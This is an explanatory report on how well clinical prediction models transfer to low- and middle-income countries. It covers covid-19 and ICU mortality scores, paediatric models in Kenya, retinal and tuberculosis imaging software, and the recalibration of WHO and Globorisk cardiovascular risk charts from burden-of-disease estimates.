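*Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested as many of the hundreds of covid-19 prediction models as possible on patients in LMICs. The data came from the WHO Global Clinical Platform, which collects hospital records in a standard format. They covered 11,338 people admitted to hospital between January 2020 and September 2021 in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea, India, Niger, Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

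The researchers began with 144 models that predicted death or admission to intensive care, but could measure the accuracy of only four. They excluded 35 because of flaws in how the developers had chosen patients or predictors, and another 94 because the platform lacked a predictor, such as a blood test or scan, for more than 80% of patients. They excluded a further 11 because the full formula was unavailable even after they emailed the developers.

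Some of the 94 excluded models could still be usable in these countries, because hospitals may run blood tests without entering the results on WHO's form. But doctors cannot use a model without its predictors, and the researchers suggest that the missing data reflect limited laboratory testing and imaging.

The table names each of the four models after its lead developer. Zhou's model predicts admission to intensive care, and the other three predict death in hospital. The last column gives the range in which the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) would probably fall in another, similar country.

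| Model | Training data from | Outcomes in training data | AUC | O/E | Likely O/E in a new country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | China | 30 among 769 patients | 0.84 | 4.36 | 1.71–11.10 |
| Berzuini | UK | 110 among 392 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.10–5.70 |
| Wang | China | 19 among 296 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 0.35–4.99 |
| Zhou | China | 68 among 763 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.20–2.35 |

The models ranked patients fairly well, but their predicted risks were unreliable. Zhang's model had the best AUC but the worst calibration, and more than four patients died for every death it predicted. The death rate was 10.9% in the WHO data and 4.3% in Zhang's, although the WHO patients were much younger (median age 43 versus 61). Age is one of the model's predictors, so the WHO patients' lower ages probably reduced the predicted risks further.

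The Berzuini and Wang models look much better on average, but their results vary widely between countries. In a new country, Berzuini's model could plausibly predict ten times as many deaths as occur, or less than a fifth as many.

All four models also exaggerated the differences in risk between patients. The calibration slope measures this by comparing differences in predicted risk with differences in actual risk, both on a log-odds scale. A slope of 1 is ideal, and the four slopes ranged from 0.37 for Zhou's model to 0.85 for Berzuini's. At a slope of 0.37, two patients whose predicted odds differ tenfold have actual odds that differ only 2.3-fold. Slopes this low usually mean that a model has fitted chance patterns in a small training dataset.

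A divide between rich and poor countries cannot explain all of these errors. Three of the four models came from China, itself an LMIC, and they did no better overall than the British one. The researchers judged the statistical analysis behind all four to be at high risk of bias, and Wang's model was developed on data that included only 19 deaths. An earlier study tested the Wang and Zhang models on 46,914 patients in 18 middle- and high-income countries, where Wang's model overestimated risk and Zhang's underestimated it. Zhang's model also ranked patients less accurately there (AUC 0.70) than in the nine LMICs.

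Weaknesses in how the models were developed therefore explain part of the poor calibration, but not why 94 models lacked the data they needed. The result for Zhou's model is less certain than the others because 52% of patients had no record of whether they entered intensive care, and the researchers did not know which hospitals had an intensive-care unit. They advise against using any of the four models in LMICs without updating them.

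### Intensive-care scores

Doctors in LMICs were testing imported intensive care scores long before the pandemic. *Performance of critical care prognostic scoring systems in low and middle-income countries* (Haniffa, Isaam and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 50 articles with 119 evaluations. Nearly all the evaluations tested versions of APACHE, SAPS or MPM, three scores that researchers had mostly validated in high-income countries.

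Discrimination was at least good (an AUC of 0.7 or more) in 88.9% of the evaluations that reported it, and calibration was good in 58.3%. The calibration figure is probably too high, because calibration counted as good if a statistical test found no significant difference between observed and predicted deaths across bands of risk. Such a test can easily miss a large difference in a small study. Suppose a score gives each of 50 patients a 20% risk, predicting 10 deaths, and 14 occur. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) is 1.4, but chance could easily explain the difference. With 5,000 patients, the same ratio would mean 400 extra deaths, and the score would certainly fail the test. The studies in the review had between 48 and 5,780 patients, so some scores may have passed only because the study was small.

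Missing data make the results harder to interpret. Only 34% of the studies reported how they handled missing values. Some excluded patients with missing values, while others treated every missing value as normal, which lowers the predicted risk. In one Thai study, 76.5% of records had no result for bilirubin, a blood test of liver function. When predictions are too low in such a study, it is impossible to tell how much of the error comes from the formula rather than the missing data. Haniffa and colleagues add that the scores' diagnostic categories may not suit illnesses such as malaria, dengue, snakebite and pesticide poisoning.

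Riviello, Kiviri and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Mortality in Low-Income Country ICUs*, directly compared an imported model with a local one in Rwanda. They collected data on 427 patients in the country's two public adult intensive-care units, which had 11 beds in total. Almost half (48.7%) died. The researchers tested a version of MPM that needs no laboratory results, then built their own model from age, infection, low blood pressure or shock, heart rate and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for level of consciousness.

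| Model | Predictors | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported MPM | 16 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Rwandan model | 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Same risk (48.7%) for everyone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. The last row is a simple calculation added for comparison. The imported model could rank patients to some extent, but its predicted risks were less accurate than giving every patient the average risk.

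The Rwandan model's advantage is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers measured its accuracy on the same patients they had used to build it, whereas the imported model had been built on other patients. They used repeated resampling to estimate how much this inflated their model's accuracy, but had no patients from another hospital or period to test it on. Staff had also recorded the coma score on admission to intensive care for only 272 patients. A simpler version that replaced the score with a yes-or-no item for altered mental status had an AUC of 0.76, not far above the imported model's 0.72.

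Imported scores can also overestimate deaths. *External Validation of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score-3* (López-Marquez, Álvarez-Maldonado and Cerón-Díaz, 2026) tested a later version of SAPS on 5,033 intensive-care patients in Mexico. The score predicted 1,560 deaths and 1,211 occurred, an O/E of 0.78. The patients were admitted between 2009 and 2024, so improvements in treatment over those years may explain some of the difference.

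### African models tested in Kenya

A model from a nearby country might seem safer to use than one from Europe or China. Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Pediatric prognostic models predicting inhospital child mortality in resource‐limited settings*. They used routine records from 20 public hospitals in Kenya to test four models for children, one from Malawi and three from Uganda. They could not test nine other models because the developers had not published the full formulas and did not provide them on request.

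The Malawian model predicts death among children with pneumonia from their oxygen level, nutrition, sex, wheezing and consciousness. Its developers had data on 14,665 children, of whom 3.2% died. Among 50,669 children with pneumonia in the Kenyan hospitals, 8.7% died. The model ranked the Kenyan children by risk almost as well as the Malawian ones, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.79, and its calibration slope was 1.04, close to the ideal of 1. But the Kenyan children's odds of death were about 2.2 times as high as predicted, so a child with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 11%. The pneumonia score also underestimated risk at Hospital B.

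The Ugandan models come from a much smaller study of 1,307 children with infections, 65 of whom died. All three models use the Blantyre coma score, which measures consciousness in young children. Only six of the 20 Kenyan hospitals recorded it, and only because they had joined a malaria vaccine study. Ogero and colleagues therefore tested the models on 10,782 children from those six hospitals.

The death rate was 5.3%, almost the same as the 5.0% in Uganda, but the AUC of the main Ugandan model fell from 0.85 to 0.75, and the odds of death were about 1.4 times as high as predicted. The Malawian model was developed using data on 465 deaths and the Ugandan model using data on 65, which may explain why only the Malawian model kept its discrimination, though two models are too few to be sure.

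Smart Triage, another Ugandan model, sorts children into emergency, priority and non-urgent cases when they arrive at hospital. Kigo, Kamau and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of a paediatric SMART triage model*, tested it on 5,003 children at two Kenyan hospitals and found an AUC of 0.82. But it overestimated risk at one of the hospitals, where correcting the average prediction meant dividing every child's predicted odds by about 4.5. That correction would lower a predicted risk of 40%, the model's threshold for an emergency, to about 13%.

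The outcome in this study was mainly admission to hospital for more than 24 hours, which depends on free beds and local custom as well as on how ill a child is. The correction did not change how the model ranked the children. A nurse who only needs to decide whom to see first could therefore use the original scores, but a hospital that applied the 40% threshold to them would treat too many children as emergencies. The study also left out children who needed treatment within 15 minutes of arrival, so it provides little evidence about the sickest.

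In the same country, one African model predicted too few deaths and another predicted too many admissions. Doctors could not have guessed the direction of these errors from knowing that both models came from nearby countries. The evidence for newborns is even more limited because researchers have tested most models for detecting sepsis only once in LMICs, usually in special-care units in middle-income countries.

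### Models compared with clinicians

An imperfect model may still be useful if it does better than the staff who would otherwise decide. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* compared the accuracy of models already in clinical use and human practitioners on the same cases. It used 171 studies, mostly of software that reads scans or other images.

| Patients | Accuracy of models | Accuracy of clinicians | P value |
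|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.7% | 77.8% | below 0.001 |
| From the city or country where the model was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% | below 0.001 |
| From another city or country | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
| In high- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | below 0.001 |
| In lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | 0.48 |

The models outperformed clinicians in familiar populations but not in new ones. Some of the new populations were just in a different city in the same rich country, so the third row doesn't measure performance in LMICs. The last row is more relevant, but only about eight of the patient groups in the review came from lower-middle-income countries.

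The review describes the results for underrepresented groups as a "performance parity paradox", in which models lose their advantage over clinicians but still match them. The data do not support that conclusion. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. A high value means that chance could explain the difference, not that models and clinicians perform equally well. With few studies, even a large difference could be due to chance.

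In lower-middle-income countries, the models were 5.5 percentage points less accurate than clinicians. The P value of 0.48 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 21 points worse to 10 points better, or wider if the calculation allows for the small number of studies. For patients from another city or country, the published figures imply an interval from about 8 points worse to 3.5 points better. To show that a model is as good as clinicians, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a deficit they could accept, perhaps 3 points, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

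The loss of accuracy outside familiar populations is better supported. The models went from 5.6 points ahead of clinicians to 2.2 points behind, and the reported P values suggest that chance alone is unlikely to explain this 7.8-point change. But the two sets of studies covered different models and diseases, so some of the change may come from harder tasks. Accuracy is also a crude measure, because if 10% of patients have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate.

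### Successful transfers

Some models have worked very well far from where their developers trained them. In *Artificial intelligence using deep learning*, Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained a model to detect eye damage serious enough to need a specialist, using 76,370 retinal photographs from 13,099 people with diabetes in Singapore. They then tested it on 1,574 people with diabetes who had visited a mobile screening unit in five towns in Zambia's Copperbelt province.

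The model's AUC was 0.973. It missed about 54 of the 697 eyes that needed referral and wrongly flagged about 263 of the 2,396 that did not. It detected more than 99% of the eyes whose sight was at risk. The researchers counted photographs too poor to grade as needing referral, which makes sense because those patients need another examination, but it also means that poor images did not count against the model as long as it classified them as poor.

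Software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays has been tested much more often in LMICs, with more varied results. WHO's minimum target for choosing which patients need a sputum test is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software clears). *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* tested a Dutch program, CAD4TB, on adults with a cough in the Philippines, Vietnam, South Africa, Uganda and India. CAD4TB did better than two blood tests on the same patients. The review *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* describes tests in Pakistan, Lesotho and South Africa. Somwe and colleagues tested the Chinese program InferRead in Zambia.

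| Software | Place | People tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB | Five countries | 1,392 | 90% | 70% |
| CAD4TB | Lesotho and South Africa | 1,392 | 90% | 68% |
| CAD4TB | Karachi, Pakistan | 2,370 | 93% | 69% |
| qXR (India) | Karachi, Pakistan | 2,370 | 93% | 75% |
| InferRead | Lusaka, Zambia | 1,890 | 90% | 39% |

CAD4TB and qXR met or nearly met the target everywhere, even in the study in Lesotho and South Africa, where 48% of the patients had HIV. InferRead was much less useful, flagging 1,234 of the 1,890 people, of whom only 261 had tuberculosis. The Zambian patients do not fully explain this, because CAD4TB and qXR both did better on the same population.

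*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on the same 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. AUCs ranged from less than 0.8 to about 0.9. The two best products came from companies in South Korea and South Africa, but so did two of the three weakest, so a company's country was a poor guide to how well its product worked for South African patients. Almost all the products generally did worst in older people, people with HIV and people who had had tuberculosis before.

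The people in that comparison all had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, which makes the results less relevant to screening the general public. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* covers such screening and reports an estimated AUC of 0.92 for qXR among 52,835 people screened at health facilities, markets and transport hubs in Uganda. But 83% of them scored too low for staff to ask for a sputum sample, so the estimate assumes that one in 1,000 of this group would have tested positive. If the true figure were three in 1,000, the AUC would be 0.83, and the share of cases caught at the manufacturer's threshold would fall from 79% to 66%. Another Ugandan study, which tested everyone, provides some support for the lower figure.

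### Why the image models did better

The image models may seem more successful partly because researchers judged them by different measures. Studies of retinal and X-ray software mostly report AUC, sensitivity and specificity, and the tuberculosis scores are not meant as probabilities, so a score of 0.2 is not supposed to mean a 20% risk. Zhang's covid-19 model would also count as a success if judged by AUC alone, since its AUC of 0.84 is higher than InferRead's 0.81 in Zambia.

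For X-ray software, the equivalent of poor calibration is a threshold that does not suit the local population. Researchers often look at the results first, choose the threshold at which the software catches 90% of cases, and report the specificity at that threshold. A clinic that used the manufacturer's setting could get a very different result. In Uganda, qXR caught an estimated 79% of cases at its recommended threshold of 0.5 and 90% at a threshold of 0.1. In Zambia, InferRead needed a threshold of 0.12 to reach 90%. Qin and colleagues found that suitable thresholds varied between products, between versions of the same product and between groups of patients.

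Accuracy also depends on what the model has to predict. A specialist can see diabetic damage in the same photograph that the model analyses, so the correct answer depends little on the hospital. Late diagnosis may make the damage more common in Zambia than in Singapore, but it looks much the same in both countries. Tuberculosis is harder to detect from an X-ray, because the correct answer comes from a sputum test and the X-ray shows only the disease's effects on the lungs. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* found that old, inactive tuberculosis can also raise the scores given by three X-ray programs. Death is harder still to predict, because it depends on treatment that the patient has not yet had. The AUCs broadly follow this order of difficulty, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this is the reason.

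Image models also avoid the problem that ruled out 94 covid-19 models, since a single photograph or X-ray supplies all the data they need. The Singapore model was also trained on data from thousands of patients, whereas the data for most of the covid-19 models included only a few dozen deaths. But a large dataset does not protect a model from a change in equipment. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites evidence that using handheld cameras without drops to widen the pupil cuts the share of usable retinal photographs by about 20%. Many LMICs screen for eye disease this way, but developers have mostly trained their models on images taken with expensive cameras through widened pupils.

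Training on the right kind of image can apparently overcome this problem. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a model trained on photographs of 16,247 eyes, taken by field workers with handheld cameras at 20 sites in India. Its AUC was 0.99 with two photographs of each eye and 0.98 with one of the central retina. The researchers used cross-validation, repeatedly training a model on part of the dataset and testing it on the rest. The results show that handheld images contain enough information to detect the disease, but not how well the model would work at other sites.

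## Can burden estimates correct heart-risk scores for countries without their own data?

Doctors use heart-risk scores to decide which apparently healthy people should take drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol. Most of these scores estimate the chance of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. To build one from scratch, a country has to examine thousands of people and track their health for a decade, which few LMICs have done. A cheaper method is to take a score from richer countries and use burden-of-disease estimates to correct the average risk it predicts.

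WHO used this method for the risk charts it published in 2019. Health workers use these colour-coded grids to look up a person's risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol. There are 21 versions, one for each GBD region.

### From one formula to 21 charts

Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues derived the predictor weights in *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts* (2019) from 376,177 people in 85 cohorts, studies that follow the same people over time. About 88% of them lived in Europe or North America, and most of the rest lived in Japan or Australia. In the first ten years of follow-up, 19,333 participants had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease.

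The formula predicts heart disease and stroke separately. For each, it starts with *S*, the chance that a reference person gets through ten years without an event. For men, the reference person is a 60-year-old non-smoker without diabetes, with a systolic blood pressure of 120 mmHg and a total cholesterol of 6 mmol/L. Each difference from this person multiplies the hazard, the rate at which events occur, by a fixed amount called a hazard ratio. If *M* is the product of all the hazard ratios, then:

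Ten-year risk = 1 − *S*^*M*

Take a 60-year-old man who smokes and has no diabetes, a blood pressure of 140 and a cholesterol of 5.

| Step | Heart disease | Stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Reference man's chance of no event (*S*) | 0.954 | 0.985 |
| Smoking | × 1.76 | × 1.65 |
| Blood pressure 20 mmHg higher | × 1.30 | × 1.56 |
| Cholesterol 1 mmol/L lower | ÷ 1.26 | ÷ 1.03 |
| Product (*M*) | 1.82 | 2.50 |
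| Ten-year risk | 8.2% | 3.7% |

His chance of avoiding both is 0.918 × 0.963, or 0.884, so his combined risk would be about 12% if he lived among the people in the original cohorts.

The next step is recalibration, which adjusts the risks to a region. The researchers turned GBD's yearly incidence of heart attacks and strokes into an expected ten-year risk for each age group. They also entered the region's average blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors into the original formula to see what it would predict. The difference between the two results gives the correction. In simplified form, if events in the region are *k* times as frequent as the formula predicts:

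Corrected risk = 1 − (1 − original risk)^*k*

The real procedure treats men and women, and heart disease and stroke, separately, so it needs several corrections for each region. But a single *k* is enough to show how the correction changes one patient's risk. The published charts give the man in the example a risk of 11% in Andean Latin America and 30% in central Asia. These risks imply that *k* is about 0.95 in the first region and 2.9 in the second. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of 20% or more would treat him in Kazakhstan but not in Peru, even though his age, habits and test results are the same.

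The GBD incidence estimates probably include some second heart attacks and strokes, which makes the risk of a first one look too high. They also include people who already take preventive drugs, which makes the risk for untreated people look too low. Kaptoge and colleagues could not say how large either bias is.

Many clinics can't measure cholesterol, so WHO also offers charts that replace cholesterol and diabetes with body-mass index. These simpler charts miss many high-risk people with diabetes. Among people with diabetes whose risk is above 20% on the full charts, the simpler charts put only about 45% of men and 25% of women above that level. Recalibration can't fix this, because it adjusts for differences between regions and the missing information is about individual patients.

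### Globorisk: from deaths to heart attacks

Globorisk, a rival set of charts, covers 182 countries individually. Its predictor weights come from eight cohorts in the United States and Puerto Rico. Since most countries do not count heart attacks and strokes, Ueda, Woodward and colleagues (2017), in *Laboratory-based and office-based risk scores and charts to predict 10-year risk*, worked out their frequency from deaths:

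Event rate = death rate ÷ case fatality

Case fatality is the share of people who die within a year of the event. If a country has 200 stroke deaths per 100,000 people and 40% of strokes are fatal, it must have 500 strokes per 100,000.

The death rates and case-fatality rates are least reliable in the same countries. WHO has to model death rates where registration is incomplete. Case-fatality rates vary by region, but Ueda and colleagues had figures by age only from Sweden, so they applied the Swedish age pattern everywhere. If strokes in some country were almost as deadly at 45 as at 75, because patients of any age reach hospital too late, the Swedish pattern would give a case-fatality rate that is too low for the younger patients. Dividing the death rate by it would then overestimate the number of strokes at that age.

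Errors in the estimates of deaths and case fatality can multiply. The hypothetical country described earlier had 1,600 true stroke deaths and a scaled estimate of 2,000. If half of all strokes there are fatal, the true number of strokes is 3,200. A researcher who used the estimate of 2,000 deaths and a case fatality of 40% would calculate 5,000 strokes, 56% too many. The errors could also cancel, giving the right result by luck. Ueda and colleagues found that their event rates were close to those in registries and national studies from several high-income countries. This gives the method some support, but those countries have good death records, so their death estimates are the least likely to be wrong.

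Carrillo-Larco, Stern and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation, internal validation, and recalibration of a cardiovascular risk score*, replaced the American predictor weights with local ones. Their version, Globorisk-LAC, uses data on 21,378 people and 1,202 events from nine cohorts in Latin America and the Caribbean. They then set the average risk for each of 31 countries by dividing deaths by case fatality, as before. For a 60-year-old woman who smokes and has diabetes, a blood pressure of 140 and a cholesterol of 5, the charts give a risk of 10% in Chile and 42% in Guyana. Much of that gap arises because the estimated death rate from cardiovascular disease is 3.5 times as high in Guyana.

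| Charts | Source of predictor weights | Source of average risk | What the method assumes where data are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 85 cohorts, mostly European and North American | GBD incidence for 21 regions | Modelled incidence is right, and countries in a region resemble each other |
| Globorisk | 8 cohorts in the US and Puerto Rico | WHO death rates and case fatality, 182 countries | Modelled deaths are right, and case fatality rises with age as in Sweden |
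| Globorisk-LAC | 9 Latin American and Caribbean cohorts | Death rates and case fatality, 31 countries | Estimated deaths and regional case fatality are right |

All three methods also assume that the predictor weights hold in every country where they are applied, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Kaptoge and colleagues found no sign that hazard ratios differed between the regions in their data. When they refitted the formula to cohorts from Asia and the Pacific, the weights were similar and the new version ranked people almost exactly as well as the original. The Latin American cohorts agree less closely: smoking raised a 63-year-old man's hazard by 39% there, compared with 58% in the US cohorts behind Globorisk. The 95% confidence interval for the Latin American figure runs from 22% to 57%, so the true difference could be small. If the difference is real, recalibration will not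 correct it, because recalibration shifts everyone's risk and leaves the gap between smokers and non-smokers unchanged.

### When the estimated incidence is half the true figure

An error in the incidence estimate carries over directly to *k*. If researchers estimate half the true number of events in a region, everyone's estimated hazard there will be half its true value. The man in central Asia would have a predicted risk of 16% instead of 30% and would no longer qualify for treatment at a 20% threshold. In Andean Latin America, his predicted risk would fall from 11% to 6%, below a 10% threshold.

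The table follows 1,000 hypothetical people, 105 of whom will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years if nobody treats them.

| People | True risk | Events | Predicted risk if incidence is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 30 | 2.5% |
| 250 | 12% | 30 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 25% | 25 | 13.4% |
| 50 | 40% | 20 | 22.5% |

With correct estimates and a 20% threshold, doctors would treat 150 people, who would have 45 of the events. With halved estimates, they would treat only 50 people, who would have 20 of the events. At a 10% threshold, halving the estimates would reduce the number of people treated from 400 to 150, and the number of events among those treated from 75 to 45.

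If the estimated incidence is half the true incidence, a 20% treatment threshold selects only people whose true risk is above 36%, and a 10% threshold selects only those above 19%. If the estimate is twice the true incidence, a 20% threshold selects everyone with a true risk above about 11%, and the country pays for drugs for many people whose true risk is below its own threshold.

Neither error changes how the score ranks people, so a test of discrimination alone would miss both.

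### Two charts in one part of India

Two of the published tools differ by about a factor of two for the same people, so a twofold error is not an extreme assumption. *Comparison of laboratory-based and non-laboratory-based WHO and GLOBORISK CVD risk scores* (Mahajan, Mallinson and colleagues, 2026) applied the WHO chart for South Asia and the Globorisk chart for India to 2,465 adults aged 40 to 74 in villages and towns near Hyderabad.

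| Result for 1,184 men | WHO charts | Globorisk |
|---|---|---|
| Median ten-year risk | 6% | 12% |
| Men with a risk of 10% or more | 292 | 831 |
| Men with a risk of 20% or more | 40 | 170 |

A clinic that treated men with a predicted risk of 20% or more would treat more than four times as many if it used Globorisk instead of the other tool. People with higher scores on either tool had thicker and stiffer arteries on average, so both tools probably rank people sensibly. But artery measurements can't show whether a man's risk is 6% or 12%. That requires counting later heart attacks and strokes, which this study did not do. Mahajan and colleagues ask for the tools' predictions to be compared with such counts before India's guidelines adopt either one.

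Published advice on choosing a score does not resolve the disagreement. *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (van Daalen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) works through the choice for Bangladesh. Both the WHO and Globorisk scores qualify because each has suitable predictors and was recently recalibrated. The review leans towards WHO because WHO's own guidelines recommend its charts. Its steps do not include comparing the two sets of predictions or counting events in Bangladesh. If the charts differ there as much as they do near Hyderabad, a ministry that followed this advice would set the size of its treatment programme without evidence on which chart was right.

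### Tests against what happened to people

The developers of the WHO charts tested calibration in two ways. They compared the corrected predictions with the GBD incidence they had used to make the correction, and found good agreement. This test was circular, so it confirms only that the arithmetic worked. They also found good agreement between predictions and real events in a nationally representative cohort from New Zealand, but New Zealand is a rich country with good records, and they could test only five-year risk.

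The 19 cohorts used to assess discrimination included 1.1 million people from places including China, Thailand, Iran and the UK. None of the cohorts came from Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The C index, a version of the AUC for studies that follow people over time, ranged from 0.69 to 0.83.

Researchers have since compared several scores with outcomes in Latin America. Carrillo-Larco and colleagues tested the WHO charts and the original Globorisk on their nine pooled cohorts. Lopez-Atalaya, Garcia-Peña and colleagues (2025), in *External validation and comparison of six cardiovascular risk prediction models*, followed Colombians aged 40 to 69 for an average of 13 years in the international PURE study. Two teams used the same large cohort in Mexico City. *External validation and recalibration of office- and laboratory-based cardiovascular risk scores* tested five families of scores.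 *Validation of the European SCORE2 algorithm* (Maung, Trichia and colleagues, 2026) tested SCORE2 there and in Portugal.

| Place and people | Events | Score | C index | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Latin American and Caribbean cohorts, 21,378 | 1,202 | WHO | Not given | 18% too low in men, 40% too low in women |
| The same cohorts | 1,202 | Globorisk | Not given | 23% too high in men, 17% too high in women |
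| Colombia, 3,802 | 234 | Six scores | 0.64–0.77 | In women, 59% too high for WHO and 61% for Globorisk-LAC |
| Mexico City, 112,262 | 2,429 deaths | Five families of scores | 0.76–0.83 | Too high for every score |
| Mexico City, 95,660 | 2,041 | SCORE2 | 0.72 | Too high at higher risks |
| Portugal, 1,216 | 60 | SCORE2 | 0.69 | Too high at higher risks |

The WHO charts greatly underestimated women's risk in the pooled cohorts and greatly overestimated it in Colombia. The two studies covered different countries and years, and may have recorded events differently. In the pooled cohorts, 62% of recorded events were fatal, although van Daalen and colleagues say most first events are not. If the cohorts missed some non-fatal events, the charts underestimated risk by even more than the table shows.

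Globorisk-LAC looked well calibrated for men when its developers tested it, but that test could not have exposed an error in the country charts. Before each comparison, the developers replaced the score's average risk with the average they had observed in the test group, whereas the published charts take their average risk from death rates and case fatality. The Colombian study compared the score's predictions with later events in people from one country, and the predictions for women were 61% too high.

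Lopez-Atalaya and colleagues suggest multiplying each score by a correction factor, and think that other Latin American countries could do the same. The factor necessarily removed the error in the Colombian data because it was calculated from those data. Using it elsewhere looks risky, because a factor that lowers the WHO predictions enough for Colombian women would make the predictions less accurate in the pooled cohorts, where they were already 40% too low.

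### What the Mexico City results can show

The larger Mexican study counted only deaths from heart attack and stroke, but WHO, Globorisk-LAC and SCORE2 also predict non-fatal events. This mismatch explains some of the overestimation. If 40% of events were fatal, for example, a perfect score for all events would predict two and a half times as many events as the study counted. The fairest test was of an older version of Globorisk that predicts only deaths. It also overestimated risk until the researchers adjusted it to the death rates they had observed.

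SCORE2's developers built it from 45 European cohorts and adjusted it to four groups of European countries. Maung and colleagues describe its calibration in Mexico as good, with slight overestimation at higher risks, but their counts suggest a larger error. In both the "high" and "very high" categories, the observed event rate was below the lowest risk the score could have given anyone in that category. In the "high" category, 1.9% of people had an event, although everyone had a predicted risk of about 2.5% or more and most people over 50 had at least 5%. In the "very high" category, 6.6% had an event, and the lowest possible prediction was 7.5%.

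The cohort may also have missed non-fatal events. In the SCORE2 study, 2.1% of people had a recorded event of any kind within ten years. In the larger study, 2.2% died of a heart attack or stroke. The figures are not directly comparable because the larger study included people over 70, who die more often, but the first figure should still have been clearly higher if all non-fatal events had been recorded. If many went unrecorded, SCORE2 overestimated the risk by less than the recorded counts suggest.

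The evidence on discrimination is much more consistent. SCORE2 was built for Europe, yet it ranked Mexicans by risk slightly more accurately than Portuguese, although the Portuguese result rests on only 60 events. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Mortality in a Middle Eastern Country* reports C indexes of 0.79 for Globorisk and 0.78 for an earlier version of SCORE in four Iranian cohorts, where both scores performed well after recalibration. Foreign predictor weights seem to transfer reasonably well to these middle-income countries, and the errors lie mostly in the average risk, which burden estimates are supposed to supply.

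### Is a rough correction better than none?

Van Daalen and colleagues, some of whom also developed the WHO charts, argue for using burden estimates. Cohorts take years and a great deal of money, and disease rates may change before they produce results. They also tend to attract healthier volunteers. National or regional estimates aim to cover the whole population, and researchers can update them every year. Using a score without correction also relies on an assumption about disease rates. A doctor in central Asia who uses the original formula assumes that *k* is 1, meaning that people there have heart attacks and strokes as often as the mostly European and North American volunteers recruited for the original cohorts between 1960 and 2013.

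How accurate the estimate has to be depends on how much the region's disease rates differ from those in the original cohorts. In central Asia, where *k* is about 2.9, the corrected hazard is proportionally closer to the truth than the uncorrected one unless the estimated event rate is more than 1.7 times the true rate (1.7 is the square root of 2.9). If the estimate is too low, the correction still moves the prediction in the right direction. Where *k* is 1.2, an estimate only 10% too high is enough to cancel the benefit. The defence is therefore strong only for regions whose disease rates are very different from those in the original cohorts.

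Guidelines have largely accepted the defence. *Diretriz Brasileira de Dislipidemias e Prevenção da Aterosclerose* (2025), Brazil's guideline on cholesterol, notes that no score has yet been developed from Brazilian data and counts calibration for Brazil as an advantage of the WHO and Globorisk-LAC scores. It also describes PREVENT, an American score developed from data on more than 3 million people. PREVENT's predictor weights are based on far more data, but its design does not include recalibration for other countries. Because weights have transferred well so far, a reasonable estimate of Brazil's event rate would probably improve predictions there more than the extra American data would.

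The objection is that nobody can tell whether an estimate is good enough without counting events, and the countries that depend most on estimates do the least counting. Van Daalen and colleagues argue that only a current cohort that represents the whole population can test calibration. They are right that an old or unusual cohort can mislead. The Mexican participants, for example, joined between 1998 and 2004, when disease rates may have been different. But this standard is so strict that a chart's defenders can blame almost any bad result on the cohort, and a country without a cohort has no result at all.

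Sub-Saharan Africa is the hardest case. Van Daalen and colleagues knew of no score developed specifically for African populations. Kaptoge and colleagues applied the WHO charts to survey data from Uganda and found that less than 1% of people aged 40 to 64 had a risk above 20%. Ueda and colleagues put the figure below 2%. These estimates are not independent, because both rely on risk-factor averages from overlapping research and on event rates modelled for a region where most deaths go unregistered. If the true event rate were twice the estimate, every Ugandan with a predicted risk above about 11% would have a true risk above 20%. The health ministry would then have many more people to treat than the charts indicate, but death registration would be too incomplete to show this.

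## How can a model be checked where deaths go unrecorded?

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients, half from the city and half from villages. A model gives each of them a 10% risk of dying within six months, and 50 city patients and 50 villagers die, as predicted. But the hospital's records capture only 60% of the city deaths and 20% of the village deaths.

| Patients | Predicted deaths | True deaths | Recorded deaths | True O/E | Apparent O/E | Predicted risk after "correction" |
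|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, 500 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Villages, 500 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2% |

A researcher who trusted the records would conclude that the model overestimates risk, especially for villagers. Multiplying each group's predictions by its apparent O/E would make the group's predicted deaths match its recorded deaths. If the hospital sent a nurse to everyone with a predicted risk of 5% or more, the villagers would lose their visits after this adjustment, even though they die as often as the city patients.

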